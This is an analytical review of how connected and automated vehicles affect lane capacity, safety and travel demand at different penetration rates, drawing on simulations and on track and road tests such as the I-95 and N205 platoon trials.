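Suppose the headway is 0.9 seconds for a CAV behind another CAV, 1.5 seconds for a CAV behind a human-driven car, and 1.8 seconds for a human driver. At a penetration rate of 20%, the average headway is 0.036 + 0.24 + 1.44 = 1.716 seconds, and the lane carries about 2,100 vehicles an hour, only 5% more than with no CAVs. At 80% it carries 3,060. Most of the gain comes at high penetration rates because CAVs keep the shortest headway only behind other CAVs. Only one car in 25 is a CAV following another CAV at 20% penetration, compared with nearly two in three at 80%.

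The next table shows what happens if CAVs are more cautious. Capacity is in vehicles per hour.

| Share of CAVs | 0.9 s behind CAVs, 1.5 s behind humans | 0.9 s behind CAVs, 2.0 s behind humans | 2.0 s behind everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 2,100 | 2,000 | 1,960 |
| 50% | 2,400 | 2,220 | 1,890 |
| 80% | 3,060 | 2,870 | 1,840 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,800 |

If CAVs stay 2.0 seconds behind human drivers, the capacity gain at a 20% CAV share disappears, and below about 18% the lane carries slightly less traffic than it does with no CAVs. If they stay 2.0 seconds behind every vehicle, each additional CAV lowers capacity.

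A time gap of two seconds is realistic for an automated car following a human driver. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to recordings of real automated and human-driven cars. The fitted time gap averaged 1.99 seconds for automated cars behind human drivers and 1.35 seconds for human drivers behind other human drivers. These averages combine data from city streets and motorways, and individual values vary widely.

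Earlier work was more optimistic. *Freeway Lane Management Approach in Mixed Traffic Environment with Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Hussain, Ghiasi and Li, 2016) used a more general formula, which lets human drivers keep a different headway behind a CAV. Its most aggressive scenario put CAVs 0.3 seconds apart, which gave a capacity of 12,000 vehicles an hour. At 100 km/h, that spacing would leave 3.3 metres between five-metre cars, and a follower that braked a tenth of a second late would use up 2.8 of those metres.

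The middle scenario assumed that CAVs drive 0.45 seconds apart and that human drivers stay 1.2 seconds behind CAVs but 1.8 seconds behind each other. When CAVs make up 20% of vehicles, this gives about 2,320 vehicles an hour, but only 2,180 if human drivers stay 1.8 seconds behind everyone. More than 40% of the gain therefore comes from a change in how people drive, which car manufacturers don't control.

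### Order, lorries and instability

The order of the cars matters too. *Signal Timing Optimization for Mixed Connected Automated Traffic* (2025) explains that one human-driven car between two CAVs breaks the chain of messages and lengthens the headway. With the first set of headways and 20% CAVs, the lane carries 2,070 vehicles an hour if no two CAVs are neighbours and 2,220 if they all travel in one platoon. *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2018) sets out a simpler model in which automated cars follow any vehicle closely, so 20% penetration gives 2,220 however the cars are arranged. A study that adopts this model in effect assumes that every automated car is following another automated car.

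Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 people in a driving simulator with different shares of automated lorries. As that share rose from 20% to 80%, the proportion of following time that people spent at gaps below 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. This was because they spent more time behind lorries, where they kept longer gaps, and not because they became more cautious behind any given type of vehicle. A single human headway, as used in the formula, would not capture this effect.

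The flow calculation also omits lane changes and doesn't address whether traffic can sustain that flow without breaking down. *Failure of classical traffic flow theories* (2016) treats breakdown as probabilistic, so the same flow may pass smoothly one time and collapse another. In its simulations, 20% automated cars made breakdown less likely because long strings of them absorbed disturbances. By contrast, Lyu and colleagues fitted their model of automated cars to recordings and found that strings of these cars tended to amplify slow disturbances, and that grouping the cars together made this worse.

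### Motorways

The older motorway simulations, several of which Zhong and colleagues list, generally found large gains. In an analysis by Smith and colleagues, throughput rose by 4%, 10% and 16% at penetration rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, about twice what the formula gives with the first set of headways. Shladover and colleagues simulated a single lane without lane changes and got 3,600 vehicles an hour at 90% penetration. Another study, of a 6-kilometre motorway with evenly spaced ramps, reached 4,250 vehicles an hour per lane with CAVs only.

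Throughput did not always rise with the share of CAVs. Songchitruksa and colleagues modelled 26 miles of Interstate 30 in Dallas with CAVs making up 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of vehicles, and found that throughput was highest at 50%.

Recent studies that give automated cars more ordinary following behaviour find much smaller increases in capacity. Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, trained automated cars by reinforcement learning on recordings from American motorways and mixed them with human drivers simulated by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Going from all human drivers to all automated cars raised capacity by only 7.5%. This figure depends heavily on the time gap the researchers chose, because the training rewarded cars most for keeping it. The automated cars were 29% more fuel-efficient than the simulated human-driven cars above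 50 km/h, but only 2% more below that speed.

Lyu and colleagues also found that the effect of automated cars on flow depended on speed. They generated following behaviour for traffic at 10, 20 and 30 m/s, varying the share of automated cars and how strongly these clustered. At 20 and 30 m/s, the automated cars kept shorter headways than human drivers, and flow rose with their share. At 10 m/s they kept longer headways, and flow fell. Flow at that speed was lowest in mixed traffic, because automated cars kept especially long headways behind human drivers.

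In a ring-road simulation, all-automated traffic had the lowest flow of the mixes shown once the road was congested, even where its peak flow before congestion had been higher. Drivers would therefore benefit mainly before a queue forms. Once one forms, the automated cars' longer headways at low speed would make it clear more slowly.

The same study estimated how disturbances grow along a line of 100 vehicles, with 100 random draws for each mix. In the least stable mixes, which had many automated cars in clusters, the 95th-percentile amplification was about 3.5 at 10 m/s, 1.4 at 20 m/s and under 1.05 at 30 m/s. Most lines amplified disturbances less. At 3.5, a ripple of 2 km/h at the front becomes 7 km/h at the rear. The ripples that grew took about a minute or longer per cycle, and a short test with a few cars could easily miss them.

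### Why some simulations find a loss

Automation can reduce flow through cut-ins as well as cautious headways. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) models the incentive, described earlier, to exploit cars that give way. In the model, a human driver weighs the speed gained by cutting in against the risk of a conflict, which matters little if the car behind the gap is a CAV. Drivers would therefore take a range of gaps in front of a CAV that they would not take in front of a person.

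Song converts the number of such cut-ins into a loss of flow for the whole road. Performance is worst at a penetration rate of about 45%, not at the lowest rates. This makes sense because each of these cut-ins needs a human driver and a CAV, and two neighbouring vehicles are most likely to be one of each when the mix is nearly even.

The size of the loss depends on how often people behave this way. In Song's model, drivers know exactly how a CAV will react and always use that knowledge. The Waymo recordings described earlier gave no sign that people cut in more roughly in front of automated cars. The model is better read as a warning about what could happen if drivers learn to exploit CAVs than as a forecast for today's roads.

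Some designs lose most of their benefit as soon as a few human drivers are present. *Can Human Drivers and Connected Autonomous Vehicles Co-exist in Lane-Free Traffic?* (2025) simulates a road 10.2 metres wide with no lane markings, where CAVs drive four abreast in the space of three normal lanes. With 5% human drivers, capacity dropped by nearly 20%, to 13,300 vehicles an hour. With 10% it dropped by nearly 30%, and with 20% by 40%. Such a road would need almost every car to be a CAV, so these results have little bearing on the decades before that happens.

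### City streets

Junctions usually limit traffic flow in cities, so closer following may not help much there. *On the Traffic Impacts of Optimally Controlled Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Zhao, Malikopoulos and Rios-Torres, 2019) simulated part of Newark, Delaware, with two sets of traffic lights and a large motorway interchange. About 12,000 vehicles entered in the morning peak hour. The study compared human drivers with automated cars that kept shorter headways, and then with CAVs that coordinated their arrivals so that the traffic lights could be switched off. The table gives average travel times in seconds.

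| Type of trip | Human drivers, 1.2 s | Automated cars, 0.9 s | Coordinated CAVs, 1.2 s | Coordinated CAVs, 0.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local roads only | 126.8 | 123.9 | 92.2 | 90.7 |
| Local road to motorway | 98.1 | 97.4 | 76.9 | 76.1 |
| Motorway to local road | 104.0 | 102.2 | 85.6 | 84.7 |
| Motorway only | 53.9 | 53.8 | 52.8 | 52.6 |

On local roads, shorter headways cut travel time by 2% and coordination cut it by 27%. But the simulation let every car pass without traffic lights, which works only if every car is a connected and automated vehicle (CAV). Travel times fell little on the motorway because traffic was already flowing freely.

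Headways did matter at much higher demand. Above 150% of the real traffic, the network with traffic lights began to clog. Coordination with 1.2-second headways handled more traffic but failed at the highest demand, while coordination with 0.9-second headways kept traffic moving even at 200%. The benefit a study reports from closer following therefore depends heavily on how much traffic it simulates.

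*MIXSim* (2026) shows the same effect in mixed traffic. It models traffic as a fluid instead of moving each car separately. At a single overloaded junction with human drivers only, the queue took 20.4 minutes to clear after the busy period ended. When at least half of the vehicles were CAVs, it took 3.6 minutes at most. On a grid of streets, total travel time also fell as the share of CAVs rose from 0% to 100%. The paper attributes both gains to the shorter time gap that its CAVs keep. The simulation shows how that gap would affect a whole network, but provides no evidence that real CAVs will keep it.

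By contrast, *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) found that throughput at a junction barely changed with the share of CAVs, staying between 55.6 and 56.3 vehicles a minute. The study suggests that the junction was already near capacity. Safety violations did fall, by 9% with 20% CAVs and by 13% with 40%, and the overall gains levelled off at about 60% CAVs.

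### Safety by penetration rate

Most safety simulations count conflicts (near misses) because their vehicles rarely or never crash. Taheri et al. (2026), in *Advancing safety through connected and autonomous vehicles*, combined 49 of these studies from 2015 to 2024. The table gives the average reduction in conflicts before and after they corrected for outliers and unpublished studies.

| Share of CAVs | Before correction | After correction |
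|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| 40% | 21.7% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 29.4% | 17.7% |
| 70% | 38.7% | 28.5% |
| 90% | 49.0% | 39.4% |

These figures are well below some earlier ones. Papadoulis and colleagues, whom Zhong and colleagues cite, had reported 12% to 47% fewer conflicts when 25% of vehicles were CAVs, and at least 90% fewer when all were.

The estimates in the middle of the table are fragile. One study of a motorway merge reported 89% fewer conflicts at 30% penetration, and when Taheri et al. removed it, the estimate for that rate fell from 18.5% to 8.0%. They observe that such outliers came from small or highly idealised settings, with simple interactions and flawless communication.

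The correction is also flawed, because the analysis takes each study's standard error to be √(S(1 − S)/(n − 1)), where S is the reduction in conflicts and n is the number of simulation runs. That formula suits a proportion, such as the share of patients who recover, but S is a percentage change. With equal numbers of runs, a study that finds a 1% reduction appears to have a variance 25 times smaller than one that finds 50%, so it tends to get more weight. The formula therefore links small effects to small errors, which is the pattern the tests use to detect publication bias. It also gives no answer for a study in which conflicts increased. The upward trend is probably sound, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

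Counting conflicts can also make CAVs look safer than they are. About two-thirds of the analyses used measures based on time to collision, which is the gap between two cars divided by their closing speed. This time is undefined for two cars travelling 5 metres apart at the same speed, so a tight platoon counts as safe until one of the cars brakes.

### How realistic are the simulations?

Simulations need data on how people and automated cars drive, and until recently there was little. *Impact of an Autonomous Shuttle Service on Urban Road Capacity* (2024) notes that earlier models of automated shuttles among human drivers were not calibrated, for lack of recordings of the two together. Lyu and colleagues have such recordings, but they warn that the high-speed data on automated cars come largely from motorways. The short headways they found at high speed may therefore be due as much to the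 type of road as to the type of car.

Simulated human drivers usually don't get distracted or misjudge gaps. As in the planning studies described earlier, they also keep the same habits whatever cars are around them, which real people may not do. In a driving-simulator experiment by Gouy and colleagues, cited by Zhong and colleagues, people who drove beside a line of automated lorries with 0.3-second headways began to follow the car ahead more closely and spent more time less than a second behind it. If that happened on real roads, capacity would rise and safety would decline, but a model with fixed human headways would not predict either change.

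*Multi-Source Human-in-the-Loop Digital Twin Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed that puts real people into the simulation. Several people at driving simulators control virtual cars or 1:14-scale miniature ones, which share a road with automated vehicles. The miniature cars introduce real sensor errors and delays, which purely virtual tests tend to leave out. In trials with cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), the automated cars damped disturbances, but there were also collisions. The testbed is too small to measure motorway capacity, but it could supply better driver models for larger simulations.

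Communication failures reduce capacity less when few vehicles are CAVs. Suppose that one in five of the CAVs following another CAV loses contact and lengthens its headway from 0.9 to 1.5 seconds. The formula's capacity then falls by about 6 vehicles an hour with 20% CAVs and by about 190 with 80%. Modeling radio communication is therefore most important in studies that predict large gains at high penetration. Zhong and colleagues modeled it by doubling a CAV's time gap from 0.6 to 1.2 seconds whenever five attempts to send a message had failed.

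The Newark study compared coordinated CAVs with traffic lights at up to twice the existing demand, but it had optimised the lights only for existing demand. A city facing that much traffic would retime its lights. Compared with retimed lights, coordinated CAVs would probably still have done better, but by less.

Simulation results are also uncertain because they vary with the order in which cars arrive, even on the same road with the same demand. At the junction in the 2025 study, throughput with only CAVs was 0.4% above the baseline, but the standard deviation was about 30 times that difference. If that is the spread between runs, it would take roughly 8,000 runs of each case to establish such a small gain. Differences of a few per cent from a handful of runs are weak evidence.

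How a simulation treats lane changes can shift its results in either direction. Kumar and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues model a single lane of traffic, which leaves out the lane-change conflicts that start many real jams. Song includes these conflicts but probably exaggerates them by assuming that every driver changes lanes whenever it helps them. In the Newark simulation, coordination cut the number of lane changes per motorway trip by nearly half, because drivers no longer had to move over to avoid cars from the ramp. A single-lane model would miss that benefit too.

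### More convenient cars, more traffic

All of these simulations assume a fixed number of trips. But a faster road attracts drivers who had been avoiding rush hour, and self-driving cars make long journeys less of a burden and can also travel empty.

In a 2026 review in *Travel Behaviour and Society*, Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly of the University of Texas at Arlington combined 195 estimates from 26 articles (Nordqvist, 2026, *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*). The average estimate was a 5.95% increase in vehicle miles, according to the university's own account (Lopez, 2026, *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*). The increase was about 5.3% for shared automated cars and 6.9% for those that weren't shared.

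Whether the extra traffic would cancel the gain in capacity depends on the penetration rate. If a lane is exactly full at 2,000 vehicles an hour, 5.95% more traffic raises demand to 2,119. At 20% penetration and the first set of headways, the lane can carry 2,098, so the extra traffic uses up the entire gain and a queue slowly grows. At 80% penetration, capacity rises by 53%, and the extra traffic uses up about a ninth of the gain. If Kumar and colleagues are right that capacity rises by just 7.5% even when every car is automated, the extra traffic would use up four-fifths of the gain.

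This comparison is rough. The review's estimates generally concern a future with many automated cars, so the increase might be smaller when only 20% of cars are automated. The extra miles would also be spread unevenly. Some would be driven at night or on empty roads, where they delay nobody, but robotaxis between passengers tend to add traffic in busy city centres. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026) reports Naz and Mattingly's warning that empty trips could as much as double the distance driven in an average city, far above their own average estimate.

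*Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?* (Riggs, 2026) objects that the review relies mostly on modeling studies, often built on travel surveys that predate widespread ride-hailing. These models typically assume that automation makes travel cheaper and less tiresome, and then predict that people will travel more. Riggs instead cites data from Waymo, whose cars drove empty for about 63% of their miles in 2023 and, more recently, about 44%.

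That is a large improvement, and it supports the argument that fleets learn to position their cars better. But at 44% a fleet still drives almost 80 empty miles for every 100 with a passenger. Those miles are nearly all additional traffic if its customers would otherwise have driven themselves, though the increase is smaller if they would have taken a conventional taxi, which also drives empty between fares. Tolls that rise with congestion could discourage some of the empty driving, and would also leave more of any gain in capacity for people who still need to travel at busy times.

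## What have track and road tests of cooperative manoeuvres shown?

Simulated cars keep whatever headways their programmers choose, which is one reason forecasts of capacity differ so much. Tests with real cars can check some of those choices, but they vary in how closely they resemble real traffic. On a closed track, everyone present is part of the experiment. Some researchers surround a real car with simulated traffic, and others use a public road while it is closed or nearly empty. Only tests in live traffic include drivers who don't know that a test is going on.

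Most of the researchers tested whether the cars could carry out a manoeuvre at all. Testing whether the manoeuvre improves traffic flow takes far more cars.

### Three cars on a Florida oval

FHWA develops CARMA, open-source software that lets automated cars cooperate with one another and with roadside equipment. FHWA tested it on a 3.6-kilometre oval in Auburndale, Florida, with up to five cars. The main scenario used three:

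1. Two cars on the main lane detect each other by radio at 35 mph. They form a platoon, with the front car as leader.
2. The leader asks a server for the rules on the road ahead. The server replies through a roadside radio with a speed and the rules for platooning.
3. The platoon slows to 30 mph before the merge. The server bases this speed on simulated traffic data, because the track has no traffic.
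4. The third car, on the merge lane, gets its own speed from the server and accelerates to match.
5. It asks the leader for permission to join, the leader accepts, and the car moves over.
6. The three cars drive on as one platoon and return to 35 mph.

The US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center confirmed that cars could join a platoon from the front or rear and follow speed commands from a server. The platoon does not need to open a gap for a car joining at either end. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) lists joining in the middle as future work, so the track tests did not cover the manoeuvre that would matter most in a full lane.

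A merging car also could not start negotiating until it was at least alongside the main lane. At 30 mph, it would then reach the end of a 150-metre acceleration lane in 11 seconds, and at 100 km/h in just over five, which leaves hardly any time to open a gap gently.

According to FHWA's *Carma-platform v4.2.0*, testing up to August 2022 stayed at or below 35 mph because of the software's limits. For road testing, FHWA suggests, among other things, more reliable lane-keeping at highway speed and sensing that would let the cars detect and avoid objects. Without these abilities, a car isn't ready for a human driver who does something unexpected.

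FHWA also cites initial simulations in which throughput rose by up to 28% overall and up to 80% at a bottleneck, and travel times fell by up to 35%. The track runs did not test any of these gains.

*Cooperative Automated Maneuvering at the 2016 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge* (Ploeg, Semsar-Kazerooni and colleagues, 2018) had already described a control system meant to extend platooning to motorway merges and city driving.

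### A real car in simulated traffic

Researchers can safely add traffic to a track test by simulating the other cars. Ard, Guo and colleagues (2020) did this at Clemson University with a petrol Mazda CX-7 and an electric Nissan Leaf in *Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic*. The real car drove on a track and sent its position, speed and heading to a computer running the traffic simulator Vissim. The computer placed a copy of the car among simulated vehicles, which reacted to it, and sent their movements back to the real car. Both sides updated ten times a second. Messages from simulated CAVs reached the real car a tenth of a second late, to imitate radio delay.

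The experiment tested car-following, not merging. The car's controller planned 16 or 17 seconds ahead and was designed to avoid hard acceleration and keep the gap close to its target. If the car ahead was a connected automated vehicle, it shared its planned movements, and the target gap was 6 metres at any speed. If the car ahead had a human driver, the controller assumed that the driver would keep accelerating or braking at the current rate. It treated deviations from this as random and left enough room to keep the probability of avoiding a collision at a chosen level. The target gap behind a human driver was 2 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.3 seconds, or 34.5 metres at 90 km/h.

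An earlier version guarded against the worst a human driver could do, which left gaps that reduced traffic flow. Accepting a small calculated risk recovered some of that flow, but the plan then relied on an estimate of how drivers behave.

Ard and colleagues report up to 30% better energy economy than with a model of human car-following, without longer headways. The energy figures are more convincing than purely simulated ones because they come from the cars' own diagnostic data. The effects on traffic still depend on the simulator, since no person drove any of the surrounding vehicles. The Tongji field test partly shared this limitation because it included three simulated cars alongside the real ones.

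### From simulation to Interstate 95

FHWA's managed-lane project, which included the I-95 merge described earlier, combined CACC, cooperative merging and speed harmonisation, in which a server gradually slows cars before a bottleneck. The project first simulated a single reserved lane with its own ramp. The results below for CACC and merging are from FHWA's *Applying Bundled Speed-Harmonization, Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control, and Cooperative-Merge Applications* (2021), with flows in vehicles per hour.

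| Share of CAVs | Capacity without a ramp | Flow past the ramp, no cooperation | Flow past the ramp, cooperation | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,412 | 2,364 | 2,401 | 92 → 34 s |
| 70% | 3,192 | 2,518 | 3,012 | 112 → 37 s |
| 100% | 3,288 | 2,850 | 3,064 | 164 → 37 s |

With no CAVs, the capacity without a ramp was 2,316. At 30% CAVs, cooperation raised the flow past the ramp by less than 2% but cut delay by 63%. According to FHWA, the gain in flow was small because human drivers already leave many gaps long enough to merge into, and because a gap in front of a human driver may close before the ramp car arrives.

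With only CAVs, adding speed harmonisation made room for 376 ramp vehicles an hour instead of 248, and total flow rose to 3,190. With 70% CAVs, more ramp vehicles tried to enter, but total flow fell slightly, from 3,012 to 2,942.

The simulation also assumed that every vehicle in the lane broadcast its position, including those with human drivers. An operator might be able to require this on a toll lane, but the assumption would not hold on an ordinary road, so the results at 30% probably overstate what the method could do there.

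### Five cars on a nearly empty road

FHWA then took five Cadillac SRXs to the I-95 Express Lanes in Virginia. The automation controlled only speed, and drivers steered. Because the lanes reverse direction twice a day, the team had a real motorway without traffic for an hour or more at a time. It also had an entrance to itself, a ramp that serves as an exit when the lanes run the other way. After these closed-road runs, the team repeated the automated merge in light traffic.

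Four cars formed a platoon on the main lane while the fifth waited on the ramp. As the platoon approached, it slowed for congestion that existed only in a recorded simulation. A roadside computer repeatedly compared the times the waiting car and the last car of the platoon would need to reach the end of the merge, and released the waiting car when those times were compatible. After the stop, the waiting car's driver had to touch the accelerator to hand control back to the system.

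The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Microscopic Simulation and Field Tests on I-95 Express Lanes in Northern Virginia* (2021) reports more than 20 runs. Ma and colleagues found only four automated runs with data reliable enough for their timing analysis. In those four, the ramp car took 35 seconds on average to reach the back of the platoon, compared with 36 seconds in the manual runs, where people controlled the speed of every car except the leader. Cooperation made no real difference to the time a merge took. Ma and colleagues attribute this mainly to the length of the ramp and the speed of the platoon, which were the same in both cases.

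The automated cars held steadier speeds. They took 64 seconds on average to settle into a stable platoon, which is 1.8 kilometres at 100 km/h. The manual runs never met the same standard, but they could hardly have done so, because it required headways within 0.4 seconds of one another and the team had deliberately chosen a mix of aggressive, normal and conservative drivers, with target gaps from 0.8 to 1.8 seconds. The human drivers' speeds swung by up to 4 m/s either way, which is better evidence that the automated cars were steadier.

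The merging car moved less smoothly, overshooting the platoon's speed, and its headway oscillated before settling. Ma and colleagues say this part of the controller needs more tuning. They also found real platoons behaved quite differently from those in the simulation literature, because bends in the road and the quality of the radio link affected them.

### How five cars became 3,973 vehicles an hour

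The average headway in the platoon was 0.84 seconds. From this, Ma and colleagues projected the capacity of a lane filled with ten-car platoons that follow one another at 1.5 seconds:

10 × 3,600 / (9 × 0.84 + 1.5) = 3,973 vehicles an hour.

If one car joins the back of each platoon and also needs 1.5 seconds, the figure drops to 3,703. The arithmetic is right, but only the 0.84 seconds is a measured average. The ten-car platoons, the 1.5 seconds between them and a lane containing only CAVs are assumptions. The U.S. Department of Transportation calls the field result "equivalent to" a throughput of more than 3,600 vehicles an hour. The fronts of five cars 0.84 seconds apart pass a point in 3.4 seconds, so this hourly rate is calculated from the headway rather than from a traffic count.

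Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the figure is a projection and note that it compares well with their simulation. However, the projection and the simulation are not fully independent, because both assume ten-car platoons 1.5 seconds apart. FHWA's report gives the simulated capacity as about 3,600 in its conclusions but 3,288 in its results.

The measured headway is more useful than the projection for mixed traffic. Using the measured headway in the earlier capacity formula, instead of the assumed 0.9 seconds, leaves the gain with 20% CAVs at about 5%.

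In an earlier project, FHWA sent recommended speeds directly to a small number of real vehicles. These vehicles noticeably reduced speed oscillations in nearby traffic, but the project's simulations gave mixed results for the road as a whole.

### Seven cars among drivers who had not been told

In September 2018, Dutch researchers drove platoons of three or seven Toyota Priuses through ordinary traffic on the N205, a suburban main road near Schiphol airport. *Cooperative adaptive cruise control and intelligent traffic signal interaction* (Calvert and van Arem, 2020) reports 34 runs over four working days. The researchers kept the test secret, and nothing on the outside of the cars showed that they had CACC. Specially trained drivers kept to the right-hand lane and did not overtake, so the test shows how other people treat a platoon but not how ordinary owners would use one.

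The route was 12 kilometres long and had five junctions with traffic lights. Each run covered it in both directions. Under CACC the cars kept a gap of 5 metres plus the distance travelled in 0.6 seconds, which is about 22 metres at 100 km/h. Some runs used ACC or manual driving for comparison.

| CACC runs | Three cars | Seven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time following under CACC | 76% | 52% |
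| Break-ups, all runs together | 151 | 630 |
| Average time between break-ups | 122 s | 49 s |

Other drivers cutting in caused most of the break-ups, although the study does not count cut-ins separately. Red lights caused far fewer. The separated cars often joined up again, and there were no accidents.

Most cut-ins happened near junctions. Before a junction, drivers crossed the platoon to reach a turning lane, usually separating its cars only briefly. After the junction, a lane ended and drivers had to merge, and a car that merged into the platoon tended to stay there. At 70 km/h, the limit near most of the junctions, the CACC gap is less than 17 metres. A five-metre car in the middle of that gap has about 6 metres in front and 6 behind. Either some drivers accept such a gap when they have to change lanes, or the platoons had stretched as they pulled away from the lights.

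An early cut-in could separate the cars for the rest of a run. In run 31, one split the seven cars into two groups, and the rear group then missed a green light and never caught up. In run 28, by chance, a single car from the rear group got through on green and caught up with the front group, which was stuck behind a slower vehicle.

Simulations that place CAVs together and keep them there will overstate the capacity gain on a road like this one. The seven cars set out in the best possible order, each behind another CACC car, but followed one another under CACC only about half the time. Platoons should last longer on motorways, which have fewer junctions, but cut-ins would probably be concentrated around ramps, where cooperation matters most.

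### ACC, traffic lights and flow on the N205

CACC gave shorter and more even headways than manual driving, while ACC gave longer headways and much less stable traffic. When one car in a CACC platoon dropped back to ACC, the whole platoon switched to ACC for safety, and its speed swings grew until CACC resumed. The test drivers felt comfortable with CACC but did not consider ACC safe in a platoon, and sometimes switched it off. Calvert and van Arem suggest that authorities consider whether to allow ACC on such roads.

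The traffic lights did not help as intended. They could extend a green phase for a platoon and send the cars the remaining wait time, but they adjusted continually to other traffic, so the announced times kept changing. The test cars were also almost never at the front of the queue, and a car stuck behind others can't use advice about when to arrive.

Runs with CACC and extended green phases took consistently less time than manual runs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Calvert and van Arem could not identify any effect on traffic flow, because seven cars were too few and junctions limit the flow on this kind of road more than the stretches between them.

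### Paths planned by the roadside in Braunschweig

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the research institute FZI used roadside computers to plan complete paths and send them to two automated cars in live traffic at Tostmannplatz, a junction with traffic lights in Braunschweig. This is prescriptive cooperation, Class D in the SAE scheme. Mizdrak and colleagues believe that nobody had done it on public city streets before. They cite a field test by Klimke, Mertens and colleagues, at a junction without traffic lights, as the closest precedent. In that test, the infrastructure gave each automated car only a time window for crossing, and the car planned its own path.

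Three poles, one of them mobile, held cameras, radar and lidar, and two wide-angle cameras pointed down from lamp posts. A computer at each pole detected and tracked cars, cyclists and pedestrians. To protect privacy, the poles sent only lists of objects and stored no images. The system combined these lists with the cars' own messages and the state of the traffic lights.

The two cars, VIEWCar II from DLR and CoCar NextGen from FZI, ran different driving software. On the approach, each car's usual status messages also included its target point, what its automation could do, and whether it would accept instructions.

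The planner then repeated this loop:

1. Take the current position and speed of every road user.
2. For each vehicle, work out the speed that the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) would choose behind the vehicles nearest ahead. Set its acceleration in proportion to the difference from its present speed, with a correction for bends. Steer it back towards its path if it has drifted.
3. Assume that pedestrians keep walking at the same speed in the same direction.
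4. Move everybody forward by one small time step and go back to the second step, until the plan covers the next few seconds.
5. Send the resulting paths to the automated cars. Keep the paths of human drivers as predictions.

If the proportion in the second step is 0.5 per second, a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 1 m/s² when the model recommends 8 m/s. The calculation takes very little computing. Finding each vehicle's neighbours takes the most, because the program compares every pair. With 20 road users there are 190 pairs, and with 40 there are 780, which is still manageable for a single junction.

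Mizdrak and colleagues say they chose the planner for speed and simplicity rather than to find the best possible plan. Each vehicle in the plan reacts to those ahead of it, and the published method, unlike the merging coordinators, does not search for a better crossing order. It can produce compatible paths, but there is little reason to expect it to shorten queues. It also predicts human drivers with the IDM, so its predictions could easily be wrong for an impatient driver.

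### Smooth turns, but no comparison

In simulation, four automated cars with conflicting paths got through the junction without a collision or a deadlock. In a left turn that the group examined closely, the car accelerated at no more than 0.86 m/s² and braked at no more than 1.23 m/s². It did not jolt when the roadside system took over.

In road tests, CoCar NextGen's acceleration stayed within 0.75 m/s² during a right turn, while VIEWCar II braked at up to 1.39 m/s² during its right turn. Safety drivers and passengers did not notice when control passed to the roadside or back. Every path message arrived, and the complete exchange usually took about 50 milliseconds.

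This is good evidence that two different cars can follow paths sent from the roadside comfortably and in time. But both turns with published measurements were right turns, which do not cross oncoming traffic in Germany, and the traffic lights already separated most of the conflicting streams. The group did not test very dense traffic, sudden obstructions or deliberate message loss.

The Braunschweig test also had no baseline. Mizdrak and colleagues write that comparing the system with a non-cooperative planner is impossible in a real closed-loop test, which seems too strong. They could not replay the same traffic, but they could have alternated between roadside planning and the cars' own software over many runs and compared the averages. FHWA and the Dutch group both drove manual runs for comparison. Without a similar baseline, the Braunschweig results can't show that roadside planning made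 the junction safer or faster than it would have been with the two automated cars driving themselves.

### Too few cars to measure flow

The table sets these tests beside the field tests from earlier sections that used cars in open traffic or at a junction.

| Test | Setting | Equipped cars | Drivers outside the experiment | What it measured | Effect on flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARMA, Florida | Closed track | 3 to 5 | None | Speeds while joining a platoon | Simulated separately |
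| Clemson | Track with simulated traffic | 1 at a time | Simulated only | Energy use, headways | Simulated |
| Tongji | Test site, partly simulated traffic | 2 or 3 | None | Whether cars cleared a junction | Not measured |
| I-95, Virginia | Motorway, closed or in light traffic | 5 | A few, in some runs | Headways, time to merge | Extrapolated from one platoon |
| N205, Netherlands | Live traffic | 3 or 7 | Yes | Break-ups, headways, travel time | Could not be derived |
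| Braunschweig | Live traffic | 2 | Yes | Message delay, comfort | Not measured |
| I-24, Nashville | Live traffic | About 100 | Yes | Speeds, estimated fuel use | Smoothness only |

None of these tests was large enough to check whether CAVs raise lane capacity. A full lane carries about 167 vehicles in five minutes. If seven of them form a platoon with the headways from I-95, the six followers save a total of just under 6 seconds, which makes room for three more cars. Five-minute counts on the same road probably vary by more than that by chance.

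To test a 20% penetration rate, about 400 CAVs would have to pass in an hour. If each car drove a circuit of 20 to 30 minutes, as on the N205, a fleet of 130 to 200 could provide that flow. That is not much larger than the Nashville fleet, but the Nashville cars had no V2V link for following one another closely. The expected gain from the formula is about 100 vehicles an hour, so researchers would have to repeat the test over many days to distinguish that gain from ordinary variation.

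The claim that cooperative merging prevents the capacity drop is also untested. The drop occurs only when a merge is close to capacity, and the I-95 cars merged on a closed road or in light traffic. Estimates of the drop at a single site range from 5% to 18%, so a handful of successful merges is too few to detect a change in it. For the same reason, the gains that FHWA simulated at bottlenecks are still predictions.

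None of the merging tests timed the drivers around the equipped cars either. A coordinator can let a ramp car in smoothly and still delay the drivers behind, which recordings of only the equipped cars would not show. Cameras like those on I-24 could measure this delay at a busy ramp if researchers switched the cooperation on and off at random.
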